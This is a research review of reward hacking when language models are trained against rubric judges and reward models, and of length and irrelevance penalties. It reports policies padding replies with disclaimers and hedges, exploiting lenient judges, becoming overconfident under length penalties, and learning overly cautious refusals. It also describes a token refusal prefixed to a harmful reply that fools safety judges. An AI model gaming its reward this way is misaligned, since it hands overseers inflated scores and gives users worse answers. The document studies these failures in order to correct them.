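They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric from a public collection called RubricHub. In each domain, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same replies on the same criteria, but its grades were never used as the reward. Any gap between the judge's score and the panel's therefore comes from the grading, not the rubric.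 Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both domains.

They track judge error with the exploitation rate, which covers only what the policy has just started to earn credit for:

exploitation rate = Σ wNJ / Σ wN

N is 1 if the judge credits a criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. J is 1 if all three panel members reject that criterion. The sums run over every criterion for 300 test prompts. Because J is 0 if even one panel member disagrees, Mahmoud and colleagues regard the rate as a lower bound.

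With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When the researchers trained larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, against GPT-4o-mini, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

Part of that rise may come from unstable verdicts rather than new exploitation. A criterion counts as newly credited whenever its verdict changes from no to yes, even if the verdict was yes two checkpoints earlier. Late in training, when the policy makes few real gains, borderline verdicts that flip back and forth probably make up a larger share of new credits.

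HealthBench scores suggest that the policy did get worse, though. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the medical policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450. So training with the weak judge improved the policy for 200 steps, and stopping there would have kept most of the benefit.

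### Three kinds of mistake

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the explanations. The examples in the table are invented to fit the burn rubric.

| Mistake | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for cool water for 20 minutes, and the reply mentions only cool water |
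| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks for a warning against butter, and the reply says to be careful with home remedies |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion asks for signs of infection, and the reply discusses infection in general |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of types was nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the mistakes reflect limits of rubric grading in general. The mistakes may instead look alike because one model described them all.

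Vague text can earn undeserved credit under the second and third rows. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) had GPT-5.5 edit 1,000 replies, deleting the content that a criterion required but keeping the generic statements around it. As judges, GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the criteria it had credited before, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini credited 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted the generic statements instead, the judges kept 93.1% and 95.0% of their credits, respectively. The required content therefore made some difference, but the judges gave most of the credit without it. In one example, the rubric required the policy to ask where a patient lived, and the judge accepted a remark that guidelines vary by region.

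### A warning sign that needs no panel

Running three frontier models on every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper diagnostic, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities.

At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample 10 replies to each of 300 test prompts. They then measure the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to these replies with the rubric in the prompt (ℓ<sub>with</sub>) and without it (ℓ<sub>without</sub>):

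gap = average of (ℓ<sub>without</sub> − ℓ<sub>with</sub>)

If the averages are −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.3. The gap approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric as it does with it. This target is hard to reach. The panel gave medical replies written with the rubric a score of 0.75 even before training, while the policy trained against GPT-4o-mini never got above about 0.38 without it.

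In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Any two rising curves will correlate, so the turning points are more informative. Under GPT-4o-mini, the gap and the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other, around the middle of training, while GPT-4o-mini's own score kept rising until the end or close to it. A developer could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training.

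But the gap can't be used to detect an incomplete rubric, because it measures progress toward satisfying that rubric. Under GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept improving until the end of training, though by then the replies had become worse in other respects.

### Correct verdicts and worse replies

To look for those other respects, Mahmoud and colleagues compared replies from the medical policy trained against GPT-OSS-120B with the base model's replies on 500 prompts. The three panel models judged each pair with and without the rubric. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when they did not.

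The table gives average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7. The last column shows the change when the researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench.

| Quality | Base model | Trained policy | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
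| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Training against a stronger judge reduced the drop in the overall rating but did not prevent it. In medicine, the rating fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by about one point with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

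Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics contain too many criteria that require content and too few that prohibit it. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria, then checked how often the policy met each kind before and after training.

| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met before | Met after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4 | 21.1 | 33.7 |
| A list of items | 17.9 | 28.0 | 46.1 |
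| Clear style or formatting | 11.3 | 54.2 | 59.9 |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4 | 25.6 | 60.4 |
| A mention of a topic | 3.3 | 35.0 | 58.4 |
| **All presence criteria** | **90.2** | **27.6** | **42.5** |
| No false statements | 3.6 | 36.2 | 39.1 |
| No unwanted content | 5.0 | 59.4 | 53.0 |
| **All absence criteria** | **8.6** | **51.6** | **49.6** |

Safety disclaimers improved the most, by about 35 points, yet the panel's safety rating fell slightly. This is the study's most direct evidence on safety padding, because the judges' instructions for that rating were to value appropriate caveats. However, the rating was already fairly high, and new factual errors may have lowered it while the disclaimers raised it.

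### Do presence criteria cause the bloat?

During training, the average reply grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues followed each prompt through eight checkpoints and found that length had a correlation of 0.53 with the share of presence criteria met, and almost none with the share of absence criteria met. But length and presence scores both rose during training, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other. The researchers say they haven't established a cause.

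The correlations with false claims are weaker. Replies that met more presence criteria contained somewhat more false claims (0.20), but the share of their claims that were false was no higher (−0.01). Presence criteria are also not always easy to satisfy with boilerplate, since about half of the total weight is on specific statements that the policy must have learned.

The reference panel is also made up of models. Against medical and science experts, its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80 in both domains, so experts might not side with the panel when it disagrees with GPT-OSS-120B. Some of the 15% to 21% of new credits that the panel rejected may therefore have been right. The judges without a rubric were prompted to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter,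 accurate reply. This standard is sensible but favors the base model's style.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained each combination of judge and domain only once, but later experiments produced much the same results. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained newer policies of three sizes against GPT-4o-mini. For the largest policy in the medical domain, the reference judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72%. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the same starting policy and collection of medical rubrics as Mahmoud and colleagues, but a different training judge. When GPT-5.4 compared replies without seeing the rubric, it preferred the trained policy's replies to the base model's only 3.1% of the time.

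Ryu and colleagues also changed the reward, which is a better test of the cause. Raising the weights of the absence criteria increased the win rate to only 8.5%, and replies stayed at about 9,100 characters, compared with 2,432 for the base model. Adding a term for whether each sentence was necessary and correct raised the win rate to 68.0%. The imbalance in weights therefore doesn't seem to fully explain the padding. Heavier weights can't penalize a fault that no criterion describes, whereas the new term covers every sentence. The new term also measures much of what judges assess without a rubric, so some improvement was to be expected.

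*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) offers a rival explanation, that the problem comes from adding up the criteria. A reply can then make up for missing the advice that matters by meeting easy criteria, as the butter reply does. The experiments changed only how the criteria were combined into a reward, with three training runs for each version. For the scores below, a model graded replies against physician-written criteria that the policy never trained on.

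| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with new weights | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 |
| Credit only if every criterion in a group holds | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 |

Changing the sum recovered between a third and two-fifths of the loss, while new weights and shorter replies recovered little. Most of the loss remains, so missing criteria could still be part of the cause.

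The same work includes a test that a developer can run before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and graded them again. Naming a relevant item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

Rubric training doesn't always make replies worse. For writing tasks, two judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model. For science, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90.3% of the comparisons where it gave a clear and consistent preference, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 1.2%. When reference judges disagree this much, a developer can't tell from one of them alone whether training helped.

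### Rubrics for safety

None of these experiments trained a policy on a rubric for refusals or harmful content, but two safety benchmarks suggest how much of the problem would also occur in safety grading.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians revised and approved 6,901 weighted criteria for 718 conversations, and a model's score is the weighted share it meets. The median model met 8.3% of the criteria that ask for safety disclaimers, and the best met 84.6%. If a developer used these rubrics as a reward, a policy could probably meet the disclaimer criteria by adding a stock sentence.

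Removing presence criteria would be a mistake here, though. The median model already met 94.5% of the criteria on avoiding harmful content, but replies often lacked practical help. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, it missed at least one for directing the person to support, such as a specific crisis service.

*Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses safety rubrics built mostly from things a reply must not do. Each rubric lists an average of 4.5 harms that a reply to its prompt might cause, with exemptions for acceptable content. A single harm without an exemption makes the reply unsafe, and the judge scores usefulness separately, so a disclaimer can't earn points that offset the harm. With these rubrics, a judge agreed with human labels on 95.34% of 236 replies, compared with 87.29% under a generic safety prompt.

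A warning can still change the verdict when it is relevant to the harm. On a request about inhaling gas from cream canisters, the judge failed a reply that described the pleasure but gave too little information about the risks, and passed one that emphasized nerve damage. The exemptions also include explicit refusals, so a judge might wrongly exempt a reply that refuses and then complies. A developer could check for this by adding a token refusal to replies that the judge has already marked unsafe, as Zhou and colleagues did.

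## Length penalties and where they fail

Padding usually makes replies longer. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, the average reply nearly tripled in length while its overall rating fell. The obvious correction is a length penalty, a deduction that depends only on how long a reply is. It takes little compute, needs no second judge, and often shortens replies. But it penalizes useful text too, and a policy that can no longer gain from length may exploit something else the judge scores too highly.

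### Four ways to correct for length

The simplest form deducts a fixed amount per token. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, write it as

R′ = R − λn/100

where R is the original score, n is the number of tokens in the reply, and λ is the price of 100 tokens. This offsets a judge that gives extra credit for every token, as long as λ matches the size of that credit. If λ is too high, the policy gains by being too brief.

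A target length charges only for the excess. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe*, multiply the reward by

min(L<sub>target</sub> / L, 1)<sup>λ</sup> · β<sup>cut</sup>

Here L is the length of the text, λ sets how steeply the reward falls beyond the target length, and β is slightly below 1. The exponent "cut" is 1 if the text hit a hard length cap and 0 if it ended by itself. Text up to the target length isn't penalized, so the penalty doesn't push the policy to shorten replies that are already short.

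A developer can also remove length from a learned reward model statistically. One way is to score a fixed set of replies, fit a regression of the scores on length and other features, and subtract the part due to length:

R′ = R − g · length

where g is the regression's coefficient for length. This looks like the first formula, but the data set the price.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, correct for length while training the reward model. They assume that a reward consists of a quality part and a length part, ρ · length, and minimize

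−log σ(r<sub>w</sub> − r<sub>l</sub> − ρΔ)

where r<sub>w</sub> and r<sub>l</sub> are the scores of the preferred and rejected replies, Δ is the difference in their lengths, and σ is the logistic function. They then subtract ρΔ from the predicted gap between two replies. As written, the two steps can cancel out. A model flexible enough to represent length will learn a gap that is too large by exactly ρΔ, and the subtraction then restores the original bias. Their other measure doesn't have this problem. They resample the training pairs so that the longer reply wins less often, which at one setting turns a 70/30 split into about 60/40.

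A third statistical method works inside the reward model. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, feed it long and short versions of the same correct answers and average its internal activations for each kind. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that stands for verbosity. They then remove that direction from the activations h of any new reply before the model computes the reward:

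h′ = h − (p · h)p

This doesn't require the developer to know the shape of the relationship between length and reward.

Finally, a developer can leave the reward alone and control for length only in evaluation. AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's replies with GPT-4's own, reports a length-controlled win rate. A simple version of this control fits P(win) = σ(a + bΔ) to the comparisons, where Δ is the difference in length, and reports σ(a), the estimated win rate for replies of equal length. This makes it harder to climb a leaderboard by writing more, but it doesn't change what training rewards. The control is also incomplete. In one experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite, a single model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending only on how long it was told to make its replies.

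### The price of a token

Suppose the penalty is 0.1 per 100 tokens, and the judge gives 1 to any reply that contains the correct answer. An extra candidate answer of five tokens lowers the reward by 0.005, so the policy gains by listing any candidate with more than a 0.5% chance of being right. In the earlier example, the four candidates had probabilities of 0.40, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. With no penalty on the first answer, the expected reward is 0.40 for one answer, 0.645 for two, 0.790 for three and 0.835 for all four. Listing all four now earns the most, whereas listing three earned the most when the penalty was 0.10 per extra answer. The length penalty also takes 0.1 from a reply that includes a 100-token explanation the user needs.

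A larger length penalty discourages explanation long before it deters listing several candidates. Removing the gain from a fourth candidate takes a penalty of at least 0.01 per token. At that rate, a 100-token explanation loses 1 point, the full reward for a correct answer. Deterring the second candidate takes 0.05 per token.

Under a length penalty, adding text raises the total reward only if the score gain exceeds the penalty for the added length. The penalty therefore removes text that adds little to the score per token, which is not the same as text that is useless to the reader. At 0.001 per token, it would remove a 200-token background section that raises the score by 0.02. But it would hardly discourage the perfunctory refusal, which flipped about a fifth of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts. If a safe verdict scores 1, adding that refusal to a harmful reply that the judge would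 otherwise catch raises the score by about 0.2 on average, while the penalty for its 30 tokens is 0.03.

A target length doesn't solve this, because everything below the target is free. A target of 300 tokens leaves room for 60 five-token guesses.

### Hedging inside a cap

A policy can pad even a very short text. Wen and colleagues at TikTok describe a 7-billion-parameter model that rewrites search queries on a large short-video platform. When a user searches just after watching a video, the model rewrites the query to reflect what the user probably wants. Nobody can say which rewrite is correct, so the reward comes from the platform's own relevance model, which scores how well a rewrite matches a video. The reward is roughly the rewrite's score on videos that users tended to click, divided by its score on videos they tended to ignore. The relevance model is part of a search engine rather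 than a judge of safety, but the policy exploits it in familiar ways.

Rewrites had a cap of 30 tokens, but during a pilot the average rewrite got longer and more rewrites hit the cap while the reward kept improving. The policy had learned to hedge within the cap by appending clauses that listed several things the user might want. Wen and colleagues found two causes. The relevance model slightly favors shared words, and the clicked videos covered more topics than the ignored ones. The extra words therefore raised the clicked videos' score and left the ignored videos' score almost unchanged.

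The cap also hid excess length, because the relevance model received only the first 30 tokens. A rewrite that would have run much longer could score as well as one that ended at 30 tokens.

The penalty multiplies the reward by one factor for exceeding the 25-token target, with exponent λ = 0.05, and by another, β = 0.98, for being cut off. A rewrite cut off at the 30-token cap therefore keeps 0.991 × 0.98 = 97.1% of its reward. Training samples 30 rewrites per query and compares the two that score highest with the two that score lowest. This small deduction can still matter, probably because a 3% difference can change which rewrites are compared.

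Wen and colleagues tested the penalty by training two models on the same week of data, one with it and one without. With the penalty, the average length fell from 27.6 to 22.9 tokens, and the share of rewrites that hit the cap fell from 82% to 38%. The average score for clicked videos rose from 0.374 to 0.394. The full reward, which includes the penalty, also rose from 1.334 to 1.352, but part of that gain comes from the smaller penalty. The comparison doesn't show how many rewrites still hedged, and the length factor doesn't penalize a hedge that fits within 25 tokens.

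### Shorter, surer and less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues show that a length penalty can make a policy worse even when it works as intended. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on general prompts, using a Skywork reward model. They set the penalty strength λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four policies at each value, for 600 steps each.

They then asked each policy 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and had it state how likely its answer was to be right. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the answers. They also gave the policies 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In the table, "confidence as a guide" is the probability that the policy states higher confidence for a right answer than for a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance.

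| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reply, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Confidence as a guide | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The length penalty made replies shorter, as intended, and MMLU accuracy did not change significantly. But the policies with the highest penalty became more confident while getting far more trivia questions wrong. The policies without a penalty stayed close to the starting model in both confidence and trivia accuracy, so the penalty, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the damage.

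Lamparth and colleagues use the term bias substitution for cases like this, where correcting one bias leads the policy to exploit another, correlated one. Here the second bias would be a preference for confident replies. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, including this one, on correct answers that began by admitting uncertainty. The models' accuracy at preferring correct answers to wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6%. Admitting uncertainty also takes words, so a policy that drops "I'm not entirely sure" saves tokens and raises its score from the reward model.

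The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the damage. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, but rising confidence accounts for only 0.04 of that increase and falling accuracy for the other 0.15. Higher stated confidence doesn't by itself lower accuracy, so something else must have changed too. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the trained policies hedged less or declined more questions. The accuracy figure for λ = 8 is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.52, and all the runs used the same starting model and reward model.

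A length penalty could also favor flattery. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 replies by eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Replies that endorsed the poster's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post. In the GRPO runs, however, policies didn't become significantly more or less likely to give in when a user questioned their answer.

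### Why a fixed test set cannot settle it

Developers often test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of replies, for example by counting how often it prefers the better of two. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such score can reliably tell a successful correction from a harmful one. They call a correction successful if it raises the true quality of the trained policy's replies without changing any other bias. A correction that changes another bias without raising quality is bias substitution, and one that lowers quality without changing any other bias is overcorrection.

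Their proof uses a toy model in which each reply has three features, which we can call length, confidence and quality. The original reward adds up all three, and the correction removes length. Training maximizes the reward while a penalty of strength β keeps the policy near its starting point. Compared with training on the original reward, the correction changes the averages by

change in confidence = −ρ<sub>LC</sub> / β

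change in quality = −ρ<sub>LQ</sub> / β

where ρ<sub>LC</sub> and ρ<sub>LQ</sub> are the correlations of length with confidence and with quality in the starting policy's own replies. The table shows four starting policies with β = 1.

| Length and confidence | Length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Better quality, but another bias moved |
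| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the fixed test set are the same in all four rows, so any score a developer could compute from them is also the same, even if the developer knows the true quality of every reply in the set. The outcome depends on what else correlates with length in the policy's own replies. If its longer replies tend to be better, removing the reward for length makes the policy worse.

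The definition of substitution is broad because it counts a change in either direction. Many developers would welcome the drop in confidence in the third row, but confidence rose in the GRPO experiment.

The theorem shows that fixed-set scores can mislead, but it doesn't show that they are usually worthless. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of ten reward models in which accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.61 with how well reinforcement learning turned out. The proof also assumes that the test set doesn't come from the starting policy. If it does, a developer can reweight the replies to estimate the effect of training, though the estimate is poor when training leads to replies that the starting policy rarely writes.

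A developer can check more directly by training two policies from the same starting point, one on the original reward and one on the corrected reward, and measuring how their replies differ in quality and in every other bias of interest. A second theorem proves that these measurements are enough to identify the outcome. This is nearly true by definition, because the measured changes define the outcomes, but the theorem does specify what to measure. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They also recommend repeating the test with a second starting policy, since the same correction can help one policy and harm another. If training is too expensive, the developer can instead have each reward model pick the best of many sampled replies.

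This check covers only the biases on the developer's list, and it works only with a trustworthy measure of quality. Someone who measured quality by MMLU alone would have concluded that the length penalty did no harm.

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, many of them about length. None reported enough to show that its correction succeeded by this standard. Five showed quality falling in at least one setting, though for two of these the fall appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the method. Twelve others reported better replies from the trained policy but did not track enough other biases, and the remaining 13 did not isolate the correction's effect on quality. These gaps in reporting don't mean the corrections failed, and many of the 12 may have succeeded.

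### Where length correction worked

Fein and colleagues tested length bias with school mathematics problems, because a correct solution stays correct however long it is. For each problem they had a wrong solution of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words, and a padded version of the correct one that averaged 477 words. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct one is padded.

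An older reward model, based on DeBERTa, chose the correct solution more often when it was padded. Several newer models chose it less often when it was padded, and sometimes preferred a short wrong solution to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long replies, and evidently overcorrected.

Removing the verbosity direction from the activations narrowed the gap in both kinds of model without lowering accuracy on the short solutions. It also worked on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models, where the rank correlation between length and reward fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for the DeBERTa model. For one of the models that had overcorrected, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31, as expected if the model had been penalizing length too much. Average accuracy on the benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

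The researchers then used each reward model to pick the best of 64 replies to each prompt. They compared their method with another published correction, which fits a curve to reward against length across replies to all prompts and subtracts it from the reward. The table shows the correlation between length and reward among replies to the same prompt, and the length-controlled win rate against the uncorrected model's picks, where 50% means no change.

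| Reward model | Correlation before | After removing the direction | After subtracting the curve | Win rate, direction | Win rate, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | 0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | 0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
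| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

Removing the direction improved the choices of four of the five models, mostly by a little. On mathematics problems, it raised the average accuracy of the chosen replies from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of the gain came from the DeBERTa model.

Subtracting the curve reduced the average size of the correlation across all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037, as intended. Among replies to the same prompt, however, it rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and for three models the sign flipped. Some prompts call for longer replies than others, so a curve fitted across prompts can be wrong within each one. GRPO compares replies to the same prompt, so a developer using it should measure length bias that way. The curve did better in its original evaluation, where policies trained on the corrected rewards gained roughly 7 to 9.5 points in length-controlled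 win rate over policies trained on uncorrected ones.

A length correction seems to work better when it still allows long replies to prompts that call for them. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment by Bu and colleagues that compared two corrections with an ordinary reward model. The first balanced the training data so that longer replies did not win more often than shorter ones. The resulting policy averaged 125 tokens per reply, fewer than before reinforcement learning. It won 25% of comparisons against the policy trained with the ordinary reward model and lost 45%. The second correction kept a separate length score and learned how much weight to give it for each prompt. That policy averaged 228 tokens, compared with 261 for the ordinary one, and won 37% of comparisons while losing 28%.

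The result closest to safety comes from *Loose lips sink ships*, which used preferences for helpful and harmless replies. Its method trains a small extra model to capture the length bias, then discards that model before training the policy. The resulting policy wrote shorter replies than an ordinary policy, and human judges preferred them 57% of the time, counting ties as half.

Explicit length penalties don't always shorten replies much. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, added one to a method that repeatedly samples two replies, lets a reward model pick the better one, and trains the policy on the choice. The average reply shrank only from 1,709 to 1,689 characters, and the length-controlled win rate fell from 13.1% to 12.2%. The penalty can act only by changing which reply wins, so a small deduction may have little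 effect. Kim and colleagues had more success when they told the policy which qualities to aim for in each reply, such as clarity or vividness, and kept the mix of qualities the same as in the original human preferences. This approach didn't target length, but replies averaged 1,187 characters and the win rate rose to 15.2%.

### What a length penalty could do to safety training

None of these experiments trained a policy with a length penalty against a safety judge, so the effects on safety can only be inferred. Safety judges may not even need the correction. Most of the judges that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested were neutral about length or preferred the shorter of two equivalent replies, and a penalty would strengthen that preference.

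The most likely problem with a length penalty is that it favors curt refusals. Suppose the policy refuses the bank-password request eight times. One refusal is 20 tokens long, and the other seven are 120 tokens because they also explain how customers can spot such emails. The judge gives all eight a score of 1. With a penalty of 0.1 per 100 tokens, the short refusal gets a reward of 0.98 and the others get 0.88. After GRPO's rescaling, the short refusal has an advantage of about 2.6, the same as if it were the only safe reply in the group. Without the rescaling, its advantage would be only about 0.09.

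A penalty of this size would rarely make the policy refuse harmless requests. Under Lee and colleagues' reward for harmless prompts, an answer that the judge gives a 2% probability of being a refusal earns 0.98 before the penalty. A clear refusal of 20 tokens earns 0.03 after it. Refusing therefore earns a higher reward only if the answer needs more than 950 tokens, as a long program or a detailed medical explanation might. If the penalty were five times as large, refusing would earn a higher reward whenever the answer needed more than about 200 tokens.

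Some indirect evidence supports this. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment by Miao and colleagues in which a policy trained with a length penalty still learned to exploit its reward model, mainly through overly cautious refusals. That observation came from reading examples, without a comparison to a policy trained with no penalty. In another experiment, researchers reweighted a reward model's training data to correct its biases. The model's accuracy on one set of safety comparisons fell by 44 percentage points, because the new weights gave less weight to examples in which a long, helpful reply to a harmless request beat a short refusal. A third method, which made a reward model less sensitive to superficial features in general, raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts by at most 0.7 points.

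A length penalty also doesn't help identify short harmful replies. A convincing phishing email can fit into 60 tokens, so its penalty would be half that of the 120-token refusal. The judge has to catch it, and if the judge misses both a long and a short version, the short one receives the smaller penalty.

Length penalties put needed warnings at risk whenever the judge gives no credit for them. If a yes-or-no judge passes a reply about painkillers with or without a 20-token warning about other medicines, including the warning only lowers the reward by 0.02, so training removes it. If the judge instead returns a probability of harm, training keeps the warning only if it lowers that probability by more than 0.02.

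Penalizing only the tokens above a target length would reduce the penalty's bias toward short refusals. If the developer sets the target at 150 tokens for harmful prompts, a refusal that includes advice can fit within it without penalty, so a shorter refusal has no advantage. But a refusal phrase followed by a phishing email would also fit and go unpenalized. The developer should also check that the judge reads the whole reply, since a cap that hides the end could hide the harmful part.

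## Penalties for irrelevant content and unsupported credit

A length penalty lowers the score as much for a safety warning as for an irrelevant paragraph of the same length. An irrelevant-content penalty applies only to text that the request did not need, so it can avoid penalizing the warning. But it requires a judge that can distinguish the two, and the judge sometimes misclassifies text.

### From passages to a deduction

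The developer first splits the reply into passages or single claims. A judge then reads the request and marks each passage as needed or unneeded, and a script subtracts a charge for the unneeded ones from the main score:

R′ = R − λ(u<sub>1</sub>t<sub>1</sub> + u<sub>2</sub>t<sub>2</sub> + …)/100

Here R is the main score, t<sub>i</sub> is the number of tokens in passage i, and λ is the penalty per 100 unneeded tokens. The indicator u<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the judge marks passage i as unneeded and 0 otherwise. If every u<sub>i</sub> were 1, this would be an ordinary length penalty.

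Suppose a user asks how to clean mold off bathroom tiles with bleach, the main judge scores the reply at 1, and λ is 0.1.

| Passage | Tokens | Needed? | Charge for length | Charge for irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps for diluting, applying and rinsing off the bleach | 90 | Yes | 0.090 | 0 |
| Warning that mixing bleach with other cleaners can release toxic gas | 25 | Yes | 0.025 | 0 |
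| Disclaimer that this is general information | 20 | Allowed once | 0.020 | 0 |
| The same disclaimer, reworded | 20 | No | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Paragraph on the history of bleach | 80 | No | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| **Reward** | | | **0.765** | **0.900** |

Leaving out the warning would raise the reward by 0.025 under the length penalty but would not change it under the irrelevant-content penalty. The irrelevant-content penalty therefore removes the incentive to drop the warning but doesn't create one to include it, so the main judge still has to give credit for it. The judge also needs the whole reply to mark each passage, because the second disclaimer is unnecessary only if the first is there.

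The penalty's effect also depends on its unit. If the developer penalizes each unneeded passage, the policy can merge its padding into one long passage. If the developer penalizes the unneeded share of the reply, the policy can dilute the padding with more text that looks relevant. A penalty per unneeded token avoids both problems but, like a length penalty, is small for short additions such as a refusal phrase.

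### True claims that nobody asked for

Splitting replies into claims is already common in training for factual accuracy. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that rewarding only the share of correct claims led to short answers with little detail. A reward that also counts correct claims can encourage irrelevant ones. When they asked a policy who Leon Wildes is, it replied that he is an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

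Their final reward for a well-formed reply is

R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

where T is the number of claims, F is the number that web searches support, and B is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference model's answer and 0 otherwise. The share of correct claims rose by an average of 23.1 percentage points on six benchmarks, and replies contained 23% more correct claims. By running the checks in parallel, the researchers cut the time to verify a reply from two minutes to under five seconds, which made the method practical for training.

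The term B covers relevance only for the answer as a whole, so an answer can include some off-topic facts and still win. Even without the second term, the formula slightly favors extra claims. If 90% of its claims are correct, an answer with ten claims scores 0.82 and one with fifty scores 0.88.

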